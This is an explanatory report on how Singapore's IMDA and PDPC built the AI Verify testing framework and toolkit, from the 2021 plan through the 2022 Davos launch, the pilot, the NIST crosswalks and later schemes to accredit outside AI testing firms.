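# How Singapore created AI Verify and the AI Verify Foundation, 2022–2023

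## Why did Singapore want a way to test AI systems?

AI Verify is a voluntary testing framework and software toolkit from Singapore. A company uses it to test its own AI system against published principles such as fairness, explainability and human oversight, and can then show the resulting report to customers, business partners or regulators. Two government agencies developed it: the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC). They first released it as a minimum viable product (MVP), meaning a product with just enough features for early users to test it and give feedback. The main dates are:

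- 14 July 2021: the PDPC publishes its plan for a testing framework.
- 25 May 2022: Singapore launches the MVP at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos.
- 1 June 2022: Josephine Teo, the Minister for Communications and Information, makes the case for it at a conference in Singapore.
- 7 June 2023: Singapore opens the code to the public and launches the AI Verify Foundation to develop it.

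### Two agencies in one

IMDA both develops and regulates Singapore's digital and media industries. The government formed it on 1 October 2016 by merging an authority for information and communications technology with one for media (Conventus Law, 2017). The government had set up the PDPC in 2013 to enforce the Personal Data Protection Act. The PDPC now works as part of IMDA and also advises private companies on AI governance, according to IMDA's *Personal Data Protection*. Section 5 of the Act designates IMDA as the PDPC (footnote in the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, 2020).

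IMDA and the PDPC, the two names on AI Verify, belong to one organisation and often share senior officials. In January 2020 Tan Kiat How was both chief executive of IMDA and commissioner of the PDPC. Yeong (2022) listed senior posts at both agencies on the opening slide of *Singapore’s Approach to Building Trustworthy AI*. Denise Wong, the current commissioner, is also an assistant chief executive of IMDA, according to the PDPC's *Ms Denise Wong Appointed as Commissioner of Singapore’s Personal Data Protection Commission* (2026). The officials who enforced data protection law worked inside an agency whose job included growing the industry, which probably helps to explain why their work on AI took the form of advice and tools rather than rules.

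### Guidance that outsiders could not check

That work became public on 5 June 2018, when IMDA announced an Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data. In IMDA's *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018), officials tied the initiative to plans to support Singapore "as a hub for AI development and innovation". V.K. Rajah, a former attorney-general, chaired the council, and the government named all eleven members that August, according to IMDA's *Composition of the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI* (2018). The members included leaders of companies that supplied or used AI and advocates of social and consumer interests. IMDA's *AI Governance Initiatives* (2020) described the council's role as advising the government on ethical and legal issues that arise when the private sector uses AI.

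With the council's advice, the PDPC wrote the Model AI Governance Framework, or Model Framework. It published the first edition on 23 January 2019 and the second on 21 January 2020, both at Davos. The Model Framework is voluntary and is meant for private organisations that deploy AI at scale. Its two principles are that organisations should make sure decisions involving AI are explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI should be "human-centric", meaning that people's well-being and safety come first.

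The PDPC turned these principles into advice in four areas:

- internal governance, such as who in the company answers for its AI;
- the level of human involvement in decisions;
- operations, including the quality of the data and the upkeep of models;
- communication with customers and other stakeholders.

For example, a company considers how likely and how severe harm would be, then decides whether a person should take part in each decision, supervise and step in when necessary, or leave the system to run alone.

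Two companion documents came out with the second edition. One, the World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), was a self-assessment guide that the two agencies developed with the Forum and with contributions from more than 60 organisations. It lists questions for companies to ask themselves, such as whether the staff who deal with AI systems are trained to detect and manage bias in data. Most of the suggestions beside the questions begin with the word "consider", and companies remained free to choose the measures that suited them.

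The other companion was a compendium of use cases in which organisations describe how they applied the guidance. It grew to two volumes, with entries from DBS Bank, HSBC, Google, Microsoft, the Australian city of Darwin and others, according to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*. The Model Framework itself contains similar, shorter examples. The drug company MSD, for instance, explained that its in-house chatbot would make at most three attempts to answer an employee's question before passing it to a human.

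Other companies could learn from such accounts, but in each one a company was describing itself. For example, a bank that used a machine-learning model to score loan applicants could have worked through all of this material and truthfully said that it followed the Model Framework. A customer who wanted to know whether the model treated men and women alike would still have had little evidence beyond the bank's word.

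The second edition provided for audits of algorithms only when a regulator requested one, as part of a forensic investigation, or when a supplier had to help a customer respond to a regulator's request. The PDPC warned that audits take time and money, may need outside experts and can expose trade secrets, and that most individuals might not understand the report. Everyone other than a regulator had to rely mainly on what the company chose to disclose.

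In *Keynote Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the ATxAI Conference*, Teo (2021) said that both organisations and regulators had difficulty "in objectively verifying and validating AI systems". A later Singaporean article on the OECD's AI policy website, *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, called voluntary self-assessment "a start" and argued that industry would have to make its claims verifiable as the use of AI spread.

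IBM, Google, Microsoft and several start-ups had already produced tools for examining models, which Yeong listed. But companies still lacked a common procedure for deciding which tests to run for each principle, what paperwork to produce alongside them, and how to present the results to someone outside the company.

### The plan of July 2021

The PDPC set out such a procedure on 14 July 2021, the day of Teo's keynote, in a six-page paper titled *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework*. The paper was mainly for "AI system owners", the businesses that use AI to offer products or services to their end-users, and secondarily for developers who supply those businesses. The PDPC planned to combine statistical and technical tests with process checks, in which a company produces documents to show that it has followed a stated practice.

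The PDPC chose 12 principles that it considered common to prominent international frameworks, including those of the OECD and the European Union. It grouped them under four aspects of a trustworthy system.

| Area | Principles and their meaning |
|---|---|
| How the model reaches a decision | Explainability: people can understand and interpret what the system is doing. Repeatability: its results are consistent. Reproducibility: an independent third party can replicate them. |
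| Safety and resilience | Safety: the company has identified and mitigated known risks. Security: the system has sound cybersecurity. Robustness: it still functions when it meets unexpected inputs. |
| Fairness | Fairness: the decision stays the same even if an attribute changes. Data governance: the company knows the source and quality of its data. |
| Management and oversight | Accountability: managers properly oversee development. Transparency: people whom the system affects receive appropriate information. Human agency and oversight: the system does not reduce people's ability to make decisions. Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being: outcomes benefit people and the planet. |

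Software can measure some of these principles much better than others. A program can test whether changing one attribute of a loan applicant changes the decision, but it cannot test accountability in a comparable way, because the evidence is in a company's records and reporting lines. The plan therefore needed process checks as well as technical tests.

The testing framework was to have five parts for each principle. The bank's loan model can illustrate these parts, with fairness between men and women as the principle.

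1. A definition states what the principle means. For the bank, fairness means that an applicant's sex does not alter the decision.
2. Testable criteria break the principle into conditions that a company can meet or fail to meet. Some are technical and some concern processes or organisation. One might be that the model shows no unintended bias by sex, another that the bank has a reasoned policy on which kind of fairness it is pursuing.
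3. A testing process gives the steps for finding out whether each criterion holds. The bank would run a statistical test on the model's decisions for the first criterion and produce the policy document for the second.
4. Metrics are the quantities that the company measures, or the evidence that it must be able to show. Here the metric could be the difference in approval rates between men and women with similar finances.
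5. Thresholds are the values of a metric that count as acceptable. The bank would need to know how large a difference is too large.

The PDPC had little to offer on thresholds. It wrote that AI technologies were young and changing fast, and that thresholds, whether from industry or from regulators, "often do not exist". It hoped to develop meaningful thresholds for particular contexts in later versions.

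The lack of a threshold limited what the scheme could deliver. The bank could report a difference of two percentage points, but nobody could tell from the testing framework alone whether that was acceptable. The designers therefore let companies set their own benchmarks and test whether their systems met them. An outsider would learn whether a company's claim was accurate, which is more than the Model Framework offered, but not whether its benchmark was strict enough. Because the company would run the tests itself, the outsider would also have to trust that it had run them honestly.

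Self-testing still avoided the PDPC's 2020 objections to audits, since a company that tests its own model does not have to disclose trade secrets or wait for a regulator to ask. Yeong said the toolkit eased companies' worries about commercial sensitivity, among other problems.

On the day the paper came out, Teo announced "testing and certification programmes". *The building blocks of trustworthy AI*, IMDA's own account of the conference (Ong, 2021), also reported that certification was on the way. But the PDPC's paper contains no certification scheme, and in November 2022 Yeong still listed certification bodies and independent testing services among the things Singapore had yet to build.

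### Stated and inferred motives

Teo gave the fullest official argument for AI Verify in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the ATxAI Conference* (Teo, 2022), a week after the Davos launch. ATxAI is the AI conference of the yearly Asia Tech x Singapore event. She began with trust. Many AI applications are black boxes even to knowledgeable engineers, she said, and a model trained on unrepresentative data may be biased against part of the population. If nobody deals with such biases, trust in the technology will erode. She had already argued that a lasting lack of security also erodes trust in digital services generally, so people and businesses take part less and the digital economy suffers.

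On this view, governance supports the adoption of AI. Teo said its aim is "not to inhibit the use of AI" but to help people use it safely and ethically. Frameworks and guidelines would teach companies about the risks, and tools such as AI Verify would give others some assurance that a system was safe and reliable. She also wanted a balanced approach to regulation that protected citizens while encouraging innovation. In 2021 she had said that a deficit of trust would eventually hold back economic growth, and that trust was also worth upholding for its own sake. Singapore's economy had shrunk by 5.4% in 2020 while its information, communications and media sector grew by 4.8%, so the government had good reason to protect that sector.

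Teo's argument is plausible, but she cited no evidence that biased systems had driven people away from AI. She introduced the loss of trust with the words "one can imagine". It is also not obvious that a test report would win trust back, particularly among consumers, who may never see one. Such reports are more likely to persuade business customers and regulators, who have the reason and the staff to read them.

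The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, saw further motives. Its analysis, *AI Verify*, published as the first anniversary of the launch approached, identifies the turning point as January 2020, when a leaked European Commission white paper drew attention to the prospect of government regulation of AI. The Commission formally published the white paper in February and went on to draft a general AI law that was likely to reach companies outside Europe as well. The think tank concluded that these events influenced Singapore's thinking. The PDPC kept to its voluntary approach, but it now expected closer oversight of AI around the world and a growing need for companies to satisfy several sets of rules at once.

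The analysts gave two other reasons for Singapore's policy. The government regarded AI as important to the economy and did not want heavy regulation to stifle innovation and investment. Singapore was also likely to be a "price-taker" in AI governance because of its size, meaning it would have to work with rules that larger powers made.

Singapore's officials said openly that they wanted AI Verify to fit rules made elsewhere. In July 2021 Teo said that Singapore would explore how the MVP could work with "emerging global regulatory requirements". Yeong listed helping businesses meet international regulations and standards as an aim alongside consumer trust, and pointed to the EU's plan to require assessments of high-risk AI systems. Two months later Yeong, Lee and Tan (2023) wrote in *How Singapore is developing trustworthy AI* that IMDA was mapping AI Verify to established frameworks, so that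 businesses selling in several markets could meet each one's requirements more efficiently. The think tank inferred that the European draft in particular prompted officials to build AI Verify, and that they feared losing investment. Teo's remarks about encouraging innovation give the second inference some support.

The documents only partly support the "price-taker" description. The PDPC expressly based the Model Framework on existing ethical principles instead of adding new ones, and it did the same with the 12 principles of 2021. But Singapore also hoped to influence the rules. As early as 2020, IMDA wanted its AI governance work to serve as a "global reference point", and Yeong and colleagues planned to turn companies' experience with AI Verify into industry benchmarks and offer them to international standards bodies. The missing thresholds were part of that plan. If enough companies tested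 their systems and shared what they found, Singapore could help decide what counted as an acceptable result. To do that, it needed companies from well beyond its borders to take part.

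## What was released at Davos in May 2022, and how did it test an AI system?

Josephine Teo announced AI Verify at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos on 25 May 2022 and invited those companies to take part. The Ministry of Communications and Information (2022) described the MVP as a way for companies to demonstrate responsible AI "in an objective and verifiable manner" in *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*, a joint press release with IMDA and the PDPC dated 26 May.

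The ministry has since become the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, or MDDI. An annex to the release, MDDI's *Background on Singapore’s AI Governance Work*, lists three aims for the MVP: trust between businesses and their stakeholders, compatibility between governance frameworks, and a contribution to international standards. Singapore hoped to contribute through the AI committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC, of which it is a member.

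The Future of Privacy Forum lists a fourth aim, to create a local community of AI testers. The community would bring together companies that needed tests, suppliers of testing technology, consultants and researchers.

Compatibility between different countries' frameworks was still mostly a plan at the launch. MDDI wrote only that the MVP "can potentially help" businesses bridge different frameworks, though IMDA had begun working with the US Department of Commerce to make the two countries' frameworks compatible.

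### Eleven principles, eight of them assessed

The MVP had two parts, a testing framework and a toolkit. The written framework set out the principles, with criteria, steps and measures for each. The toolkit was software that a company could download and run on its own computers. It performed technical tests on an AI model, recorded the results of process checks and produced a report for developers, managers or business partners.

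The PDPC's July 2021 plan had 12 principles. The 2022 framework had 11, because the agencies merged repeatability and reproducibility into one. They also put transparency in its own group, which raised the number of groups from four to five. The MVP assessed eight of the 11 principles, three through both technical tests and process checks and five through process checks alone.

| Group | Principle | Technical test | What the process checks look for |
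|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency | None | Information for affected people about the system's use, limits and risks |
| How the model reaches a decision | Explainability | Which factors contribute to the output | Reasons for choosing this model over others |
| | Repeatability and reproducibility | None | Records of where the model and its data came from |
| Safety and resilience | Safety | None | Risk assessments and measures against known risks |
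| | Robustness | Whether the model copes with unexpected inputs | A review of what could degrade performance, including attacks |
| | Security | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Fairness | Fairness | Whether results are biased on attributes such as sex | A strategy for choosing fairness measures |
| | Data governance | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Management and oversight | Accountability | None | Clear internal responsibility for the system |
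| | Human agency and oversight | None | A defined role for people in controlling the system |
| | Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | Not assessed | Not assessed |

MDDI said the agencies wanted the selection to include at least one principle from each group, and preferred principles for which open-source tools or established methods already existed. They also wanted to draw on existing testing and certification schemes for cybersecurity and data governance rather than duplicate them, which explains two of the three omissions. MDDI gave no reason for leaving out inclusive growth, but it is hard to think of an established method for measuring whether one company's model benefits society.

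For the process checks, the report stated whether the required documents were present, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A careless risk assessment could therefore receive the same "yes" as a thorough one.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) gives an idea of the result, though it uses the 2023 version and a mock credit model. The fictional company answers 85 process checks: 32 "yes", 29 "no" and 24 "not applicable". The report gives no overall grade. For each principle, it lists the criteria the company has not met and explains what could go wrong as a result.

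### From a principle to a measurement

Explainability shows how the parts of the testing framework fit together. The Future of Privacy Forum traced it from one end to the other:

1. The definition is the "ability to assess the factors that led to" a system's decision, along with its overall behaviour, outcomes and implications.
2. There are two testable criteria. The company runs methods that help users understand what drives the model, and it shows a preference for models that can explain their decisions or are easy to interpret in the first place.
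3. For the first criterion, the testing process is a technical test of how much each feature contributes to the output. A feature is one item of input, such as an applicant's income. For the second, the company documents its reasons for choosing the model, along with the risks and trade-offs.
4. The metric for the first criterion is the set of contributions that a tool such as SHAP calculates. For the second, it is the documented evidence that the company weighed these matters.

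The toolkit used SHAP, an open-source library, for this test. SHAP applies a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Suppose a bank's model uses only two features, income and age, and predicts a 10% risk of default for the average applicant and 30% for one applicant. SHAP divides the extra 20 percentage points between income and age.

If the model takes account of the applicant's income first, the prediction rises from 10% to 22%, and adding age brings it to 30%, so income contributes 12 points and age 8. In the opposite order, age raises the prediction from 10% to 14% and income raises it to 30%, so age contributes 4 points and income 16. SHAP averages the two orders, giving income 14 points and age 6, which add up to the full 20-point rise. With more features there are many more orders, and the software often has to estimate the average.

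To describe a whole model, the software combines the sizes of these contributions across many predictions and ranks the features. The foundation's sample report has a bar chart of eight features for the credit model, among them loan amount, income, gender and race. The chart shows that the model makes some use of gender and race, but the test cannot determine whether a lender should use them.

Outsiders may also see less than the engineers do. The AI Verify Foundation advises a company to consider grouping features into broader categories if full disclosure would compromise intellectual property, confidentiality or safety. A customer might then read that "personal details" influenced the decision, without learning which ones.

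### The robustness and fairness tests

For robustness, the toolkit drew on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, another open-source library. The 2023 sample report gives an example of a robustness test, in which the software alters the test data to try to change a mock credit model's predictions, then compares the model's accuracy before and after. Accuracy falls from 50% to 26%. The foundation described this drop as large, but gave no figure for an acceptable one.

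The toolkit tested fairness with AIF360, which came from IBM, and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft. To test a hiring model, for example, a company would name the attribute it wanted to examine, such as sex. It would supply test data that included the "ground truth", meaning which applicants were in fact qualified. It would then choose a measure of fairness with the help of the toolkit's "guided fairness tree".

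Suppose the company chooses the true-positive rate, the share of qualified applicants the model accepts. The test data contain 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women. The model accepts 80 of the men and 60 of the women, so the rates are 0.80 and 0.60, a gap of 0.20. A qualified woman is therefore twice as likely as a qualified man to be rejected.

The report would show the gap of 0.20 but not whether the model had passed, because the MVP still had no thresholds. The 2023 sample report also leaves that decision to the company. If the company considers a gap negligible and acceptable, the foundation recommends no further action.

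The choice of measure can matter just as much. Suppose the model also accepts 20 unqualified men and 15 unqualified women. The company could choose the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted applicants who are unqualified. This is one of the two measures in the sample report.

| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Qualified applicants accepted | 80 | 60 | |
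| Unqualified applicants accepted | 20 | 15 | |
| True-positive rate | 80 / 100 = 0.80 | 60 / 100 = 0.60 | 0.20 |
| False discovery rate | 20 / 100 = 0.20 | 15 / 75 = 0.20 | 0 |

The gap disappears on this second measure, so the company could truthfully report that it had found no difference between men and women. In *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2021) explained that some definitions of fairness conflict, and that the best choice depends on ethical standards and legal requirements. To address this, the MVP included a process check on whether the company had a strategy for choosing measures that suited the system's purpose. If someone read that strategy, an opportunistic choice would be harder to defend.

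The test can, however, detect bias that the framework's short definition of fairness misses. Under that definition, a system is fair if its decision stays the same when an attribute such as sex changes. A hiring model that is not given an applicant's sex would meet this condition, but it could still reject qualified women more often than qualified men, for example by marking down career breaks. Comparing true-positive rates would expose the difference.

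These tests worked only on certain kinds of model. MDDI listed binary classifiers, which sort cases into two categories, and regression models, which predict a number, though the robustness test did not yet work on the latter. The toolkit handled data in tables, had limited support for images and accepted models of up to about two gigabytes. It could have tested the hiring model, but not a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT, which came out six months later.

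### The argument over self-testing

In the launch documents, the Ministry of Communications and Information stated that the MVP "does not define ethical standards" and does not guarantee that a tested system is completely safe or free from risks or biases.

The main argument for letting companies run the tests themselves is still confidentiality, since the model and data stay inside the company. Companies all use the same software, so they still have a common basis for declaring their results. These advantages mattered especially because the scheme was voluntary, and a company that disliked the terms could stay away.

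The weakness is that the company makes nearly all the choices that affect the result. It names the sensitive attributes, picks the measure, supplies the test data and sets the benchmark. It can also keep an embarrassing report to itself. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on independent audits of AI, points to an "acute potential for conflicts of interest" in audits that a company carries out itself (first-party) or has a contractor carry out (second-party). It also criticises internal reviews for relying on companies' own choice of principles. The second criticism only partly applies to AI Verify, because its principles came from international frameworks, though the company still set the benchmarks.

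A week after the launch, Teo said that companies could use "objective tests and audits" to show that their systems met "performance benchmarks they have declared". The tests were objective in that the software should calculate the same gap for anyone who gave it the same model, data and settings. An independent auditor would normally check those inputs, but the MVP did not require anyone outside the company to do so.

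How much this matters depends on who reads the report. A company that wants to find faults in its own model has little reason to cheat, so self-testing makes sense for that purpose. A customer deciding whether to trust a supplier is in a much weaker position and would need to know at least how the supplier chose its data and benchmark. In *Governing intelligence*, Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) raised a similar concern about Singapore's voluntary approach as a whole, arguing that the lack of strict regulatory mechanisms leaves long-term accountability in question.

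Singapore has since moved towards outside testers. By June 2023, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) described the framework as suitable for "self or independent assessment". GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reported that the foundation would start accrediting private testing firms in the third quarter of 2026.

Few other governments have made evaluation compulsory. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules for general-purpose AI in places that host no leading developer. Outside the EU, it found no jurisdiction that places a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

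### Was it the world's first?

Singapore called AI Verify "the world's first AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit". Law firms repeated the phrase in client bulletins, as did Allen and colleagues in an academic study, without comparing AI Verify with earlier tools.

The claim should be read narrowly, because the libraries that did the measuring already existed and anyone could download them. Singapore also had its own forerunner in Veritas, an open-source toolkit that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2022), the country's central bank and financial regulator, announced in February 2022. Produced by a consortium of 27 industry players, Veritas automated fairness measurement for banks and insurers and came with a checklist covering fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. The central bank was already working with IMDA and the PDPC to include Veritas in their testing framework.

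AI Verify was broader. It applied to any industry, covered eight principles and combined software tests and document checks in one report that both managers and engineers could read. Piyush Gupta, the chief executive of DBS, which had helped to test it, said in IMDA's *Quotes from Industry and Partners* that Singapore's regulators had "moved beyond high-level principles and guidelines". This was a fair description of the advance, which lay in combining the tests and checks in one package and in the government's backing. The package itself was useful to companies that had never known which tests to run.

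In May 2022 only companies that registered for the pilot received the toolkit. Sarah Cameron, a technology lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Singapore launches world’s first AI testing framework and toolkit*, pointed out that nobody else could fully assess it. The pilot was also meant to start work on the missing thresholds, according to Rahmat Lim's *Singapore launches AI Verify to promote transparency and invites organisations to pilot* (2022).

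## What happened in the international pilot?

The international pilot ran from the Davos launch in May 2022 to June 2023, when Singapore opened the code to everyone. A small group of companies had already tried earlier versions of AI Verify, and the foundation sometimes also calls that work piloting. The tests at Singapore Airlines and at X0PA, a hiring-software company, began before the pilot.

### The ten early participants

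At the launch, the Ministry of Communications and Information named ten companies that had "tested and/or provided feedback". It counted NCS, an IT services company, and the Land Transport Authority, a government agency, as one participant. IMDA published statements from all of them, which give some idea of what each did.

| Participant | Its stated part in the work |
|---|---|
| AWS, Amazon's cloud business | Contributed to the framework and toolkit |
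| DBS Bank | Helped IMDA develop and test "some of their approaches" |
| Google | Contributed to the MVP |
| Meta | Mentioned no specific part |
| Microsoft | Mentioned no specific part |
| NCS and the Land Transport Authority | Tested the software on a transport project |
| Singapore Airlines | Contributed expertise in data science and AI |
| Standard Chartered Bank | "Supported" the framework |
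| UCARE.AI | Mentioned a working relationship with the agencies since 2019, but no test |
| X0PA.AI | Worked on the toolkit with IMDA |

NCS gave the most specific account. Its chief executive, Ng Kuo Pin, said the company had tested the alpha version, an early and incomplete one, in April 2022. Neither NCS nor the Land Transport Authority said what the AI system did or what the test found. Several of the others may have been advisers rather than testers, so saying that ten companies had tested AI Verify would be an overstatement.

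The list has also changed. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* adds Basis.AI and counts the Land Transport Authority separately, for a total of twelve.

### What IMDA offered and hoped to get

At the ATxAI conference on 1 June 2022, a week after Davos, Teo invited a wider group to join the pilot. IMDA (2022) reported that she wanted participants to help improve AI Verify, develop benchmarks and find better ways to explain an AI system's behaviour to staff, business partners and customers. According to Pinsent Masons, some companies that had used the MVP praised it on a panel at the conference. They were almost certainly early testers, since the pilot was only a week old.

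Companies that joined the pilot received early access to the full framework and toolkit, and could show the resulting reports to their stakeholders. In return, IMDA wanted feedback on whether the MVP met their needs. According to the law firm Rahmat Lim, it also hoped to learn whether the MVP worked on a wider range of AI systems, find gaps that researchers and software suppliers could fill, and collect good practices. IMDA planned to release an updated version at the end of the pilot.

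Participants could also join an AI Testing Community alongside policymakers, regulators and suppliers of testing technology. According to *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, IMDA and the PDPC planned roundtables where companies could talk to regulators while policy was still at an early stage. They also planned workshops where each industry would try to agree on the benchmarks Singapore wanted to offer standards bodies.

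For example, twenty banks could have measured the gap in approval rates between men and women with similar finances, shared their results, and discussed how large a gap a lender should accept. But one of the toolkit's main attractions was that a company could keep its model and data to itself. IMDA presented the community as an opportunity, not a condition of taking part. A bank with a large gap had an obvious reason not to share its results, so the companies most willing to share would probably have been those with the best results.

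### Singapore Airlines and its chatbot

According to the AI Verify Foundation's *From beta testing to success*, Singapore Airlines joined the beta testing before the minimum viable product came out. It chose to test Joey, a chatbot it had built in-house to answer employees' human resources questions and launched in April 2021.

Joey used a language model to find and rank the documents most relevant to an employee's question. The toolkit supported only a few types of model, and this was not one of them, so the airline used the written framework and carried out process checks where it could.

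Even so, the work took a substantial amount of time. Staff had to learn how AI Verify organised its principles and criteria, and how these applied to technical tests and process checks. They also had to set up a suitable computing environment and document everything they found. Afterwards the airline reported three improvements:

- It added tests of the relevant principles at different stages of its AI development process.
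- It improved its model card, a short document that describes a model and its limits, and introduced a visual aid to quantify how well a model can be explained.
- It continued to educate all its staff about responsible AI.

The first two changed how the airline builds AI, while the third continued existing work. The case is good evidence that companies could benefit from the written framework even when the software did not help them. It is much weaker evidence about the chatbot, Joey, because the foundation does not report how often Joey gave wrong answers or whether it served some employees worse than others. Process checks cannot measure either.

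### X0PA and IBM

X0PA, which sells software that helps employers select candidates, had a model that the toolkit could test. The model predicts which applicants an employer will shortlist. It uses gradient boosting, which combines many simple models, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

X0PA took part in the alpha testing in 2022. It spent about two weeks learning AI Verify's functions, data requirements and outputs, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Minimising Biases in Hiring*. It then built a data pipeline that converts its records into AI Verify's standard format, so it can check for bias at any time. The fairness measures helped X0PA see where bias might arise and choose which features to use in training. X0PA has kept using the toolkit, which suggests it found the tests useful, but the foundation gives no figures for bias before or after.

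X0PA AI also uses AI Verify in its marketing, describing itself on its website as the first hiring-technology platform to achieve "AI VERIFY certification". But AI Verify does not certify AI systems, as officials made clear in *Singapore's Approach to AI Governance* (2023), an IMDA presentation to the AI committee of ISO and IEC. An employer who reads X0PA's claim could easily assume that an outside body had examined and approved the software.

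IBM joined the international pilot and used AI Verify on credit risk, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *IBM's Journey Towards Responsible AI Adoption with AI Verify*. IBM called AI Verify a good start, but thought the technical tests for robustness, explainability and fairness would benefit from more international work because the science was still young. These were the only technical tests in the MVP.

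IBM had reasons to judge AI Verify favorably, since the toolkit included IBM's fairness library, AIF360, and IBM planned to support AI Verify's framework in its AI governance platform. Its criticism therefore deserves more weight than its praise.

### How many companies took part?

AI Verify "attracted the interest" of more than 50 local and multinational companies, including IBM, Dell, Hitachi and UBS, according to the official press release that announced the foundation in June 2023. The release appears in Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023). AAP's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* has the same wording, but it is a news agency's copy of the release, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure.

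Interest could mean anything from an enquiry to a finished test report. There appears to be no published count of the companies that registered, the tests they completed or the faults they found, or any summary of their feedback. IMDA may not know all of this, since companies ran the toolkit on their own computers. In its presentation to the standards committee, IMDA measured "traction from industry" by the foundation's membership, which had passed 100 by November 2023, but a company can join the foundation without testing anything.

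The individual accounts do not supply the missing information. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify users* lists seven. Besides the three above, one is from Dell and one is from STRIDES Digital, which uses AI to predict whether charging points for electric vehicles are occupied. The other two feature Resaro, a company that tests AI systems. The foundation introduces the seven as stories of how companies "have benefitted". It does ask new contributors, in a questionnaire, about difficulties and how long the testing took, but a company that gave up halfway has little reason to fill it in.

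IMDA produced the updated version it had promised. The MVP had assessed eight of the 11 principles, and by late 2023 the framework covered all 11 with more than 80 process checks. Without the participants' feedback, outsiders cannot tell how much of this improvement came from the pilot.

The benchmarks were still missing in 2023. IMDA offered the standards committee its process checks that year, but these do not set thresholds. By then, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk*, the agencies hoped that the worldwide community of AI testers, with access to the open code, would move towards workable standards for different industries.

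### The conditions for success

While the pilot was still running, the Future of Privacy Forum set out what AI Verify would need if companies were to adopt it widely:

- Companies should be able to use it at little or no cost.
- IMDA would have to convince them of its value. It would need to show that the tests were sound, that they worked on more and newer kinds of model, and that they did not endanger trade secrets.
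- AI Verify had to stay relevant to rules and frameworks elsewhere, such as the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The think tank thought this was perhaps the most important condition.

Singapore met the financial part of the first condition in June 2023, when it made the code free, but Singapore Airlines found that using it still took staff time. The published evidence on the second condition is a handful of favourable accounts. Singapore has made the most visible progress on the third.

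In October 2023, IMDA and NIST published a "crosswalk", a table that matches items in AI Verify to those in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's framework, released in January 2023, is voluntary and divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

Officials compared the two frameworks item by item, and one item can match several in the other framework. For example, one of AI Verify's accountability checks corresponds to two categories under "govern", so a company that has prepared documents for that check can reuse them for both. In the other direction, NIST (2023) matches the first "govern" category, which is about having effective policies and practices on AI risk, to checks under eight of AI Verify's principles, including transparency, safety and fairness.

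The crosswalk leaves out the toolkit's technical tests because NIST's framework has no testing software to match them with. The tests can still be useful to a company that follows the framework. For instance, NIST suggests comparing a system's error rates across groups, which the fairness test can do.

Two more crosswalks followed. The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* lists one that covers ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. In the other, NIST (2025) matched AI Verify to its profile for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

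The three crosswalks should save paperwork for companies that work with more than one framework. But they all link AI Verify to voluntary frameworks or standards, so they are less useful to a company mainly concerned with a binding law such as the AI Act. They also drew little on the pilot, since officials could compare the texts without knowing any company's test results.

### From self-testing to outside testers

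In Singapore's next large trial, outside specialists ran the tests. IMDA and the foundation announced the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 and paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations using generative AI. The organisations came from ten industries, including finance and healthcare, according to IMDA's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025). The testers examined whole applications, such as a customer-service assistant, rather than the underlying models. They did most of the work in March and April, and IMDA presented the findings in May.

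This time IMDA published the number of participants and a main finding, that the risks often depend on industry, use, culture, language and organisation. The testers found it hard to narrow these risks down to specific tests, and IMDA recommended involving subject experts throughout an application's life.

The finding helps to explain why benchmarks have been so hard to produce. If the acceptable error rate differs between a hospital's assistant and a bank's, and perhaps between hospitals, no single rate will suit them all. The pilot covered only generative AI, but the same difficulty probably applies to the older kinds of model that AI Verify tests.

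IMDA used lessons from the pilot to draft a Starter Kit, a guide to testing generative AI applications. The draft covered four common risks: false statements, undesirable content, data leaks and prompts designed to make the system misbehave. In July 2025 IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which tries to match companies with testers. Regulators may observe if the company agrees, but the AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns companies not to expect regulatory certainty in return.

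Singapore Airlines relied on its own process checks for Joey. But Resaro, working with IMDA, later tested another of the airline's tools, a search assistant that finds relevant documents and uses them to write an answer.

Companies that want an outside tester still have to find a competent one. On 18 May 2026, Teo announced a scheme to accredit testing firms, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The foundation launched it on 14 October as the AI Tester Accreditation Programme. Five firms qualified at the start: Resaro, PwC Singapore, Vulcan, Knovel Engineering and AIDX Tech, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

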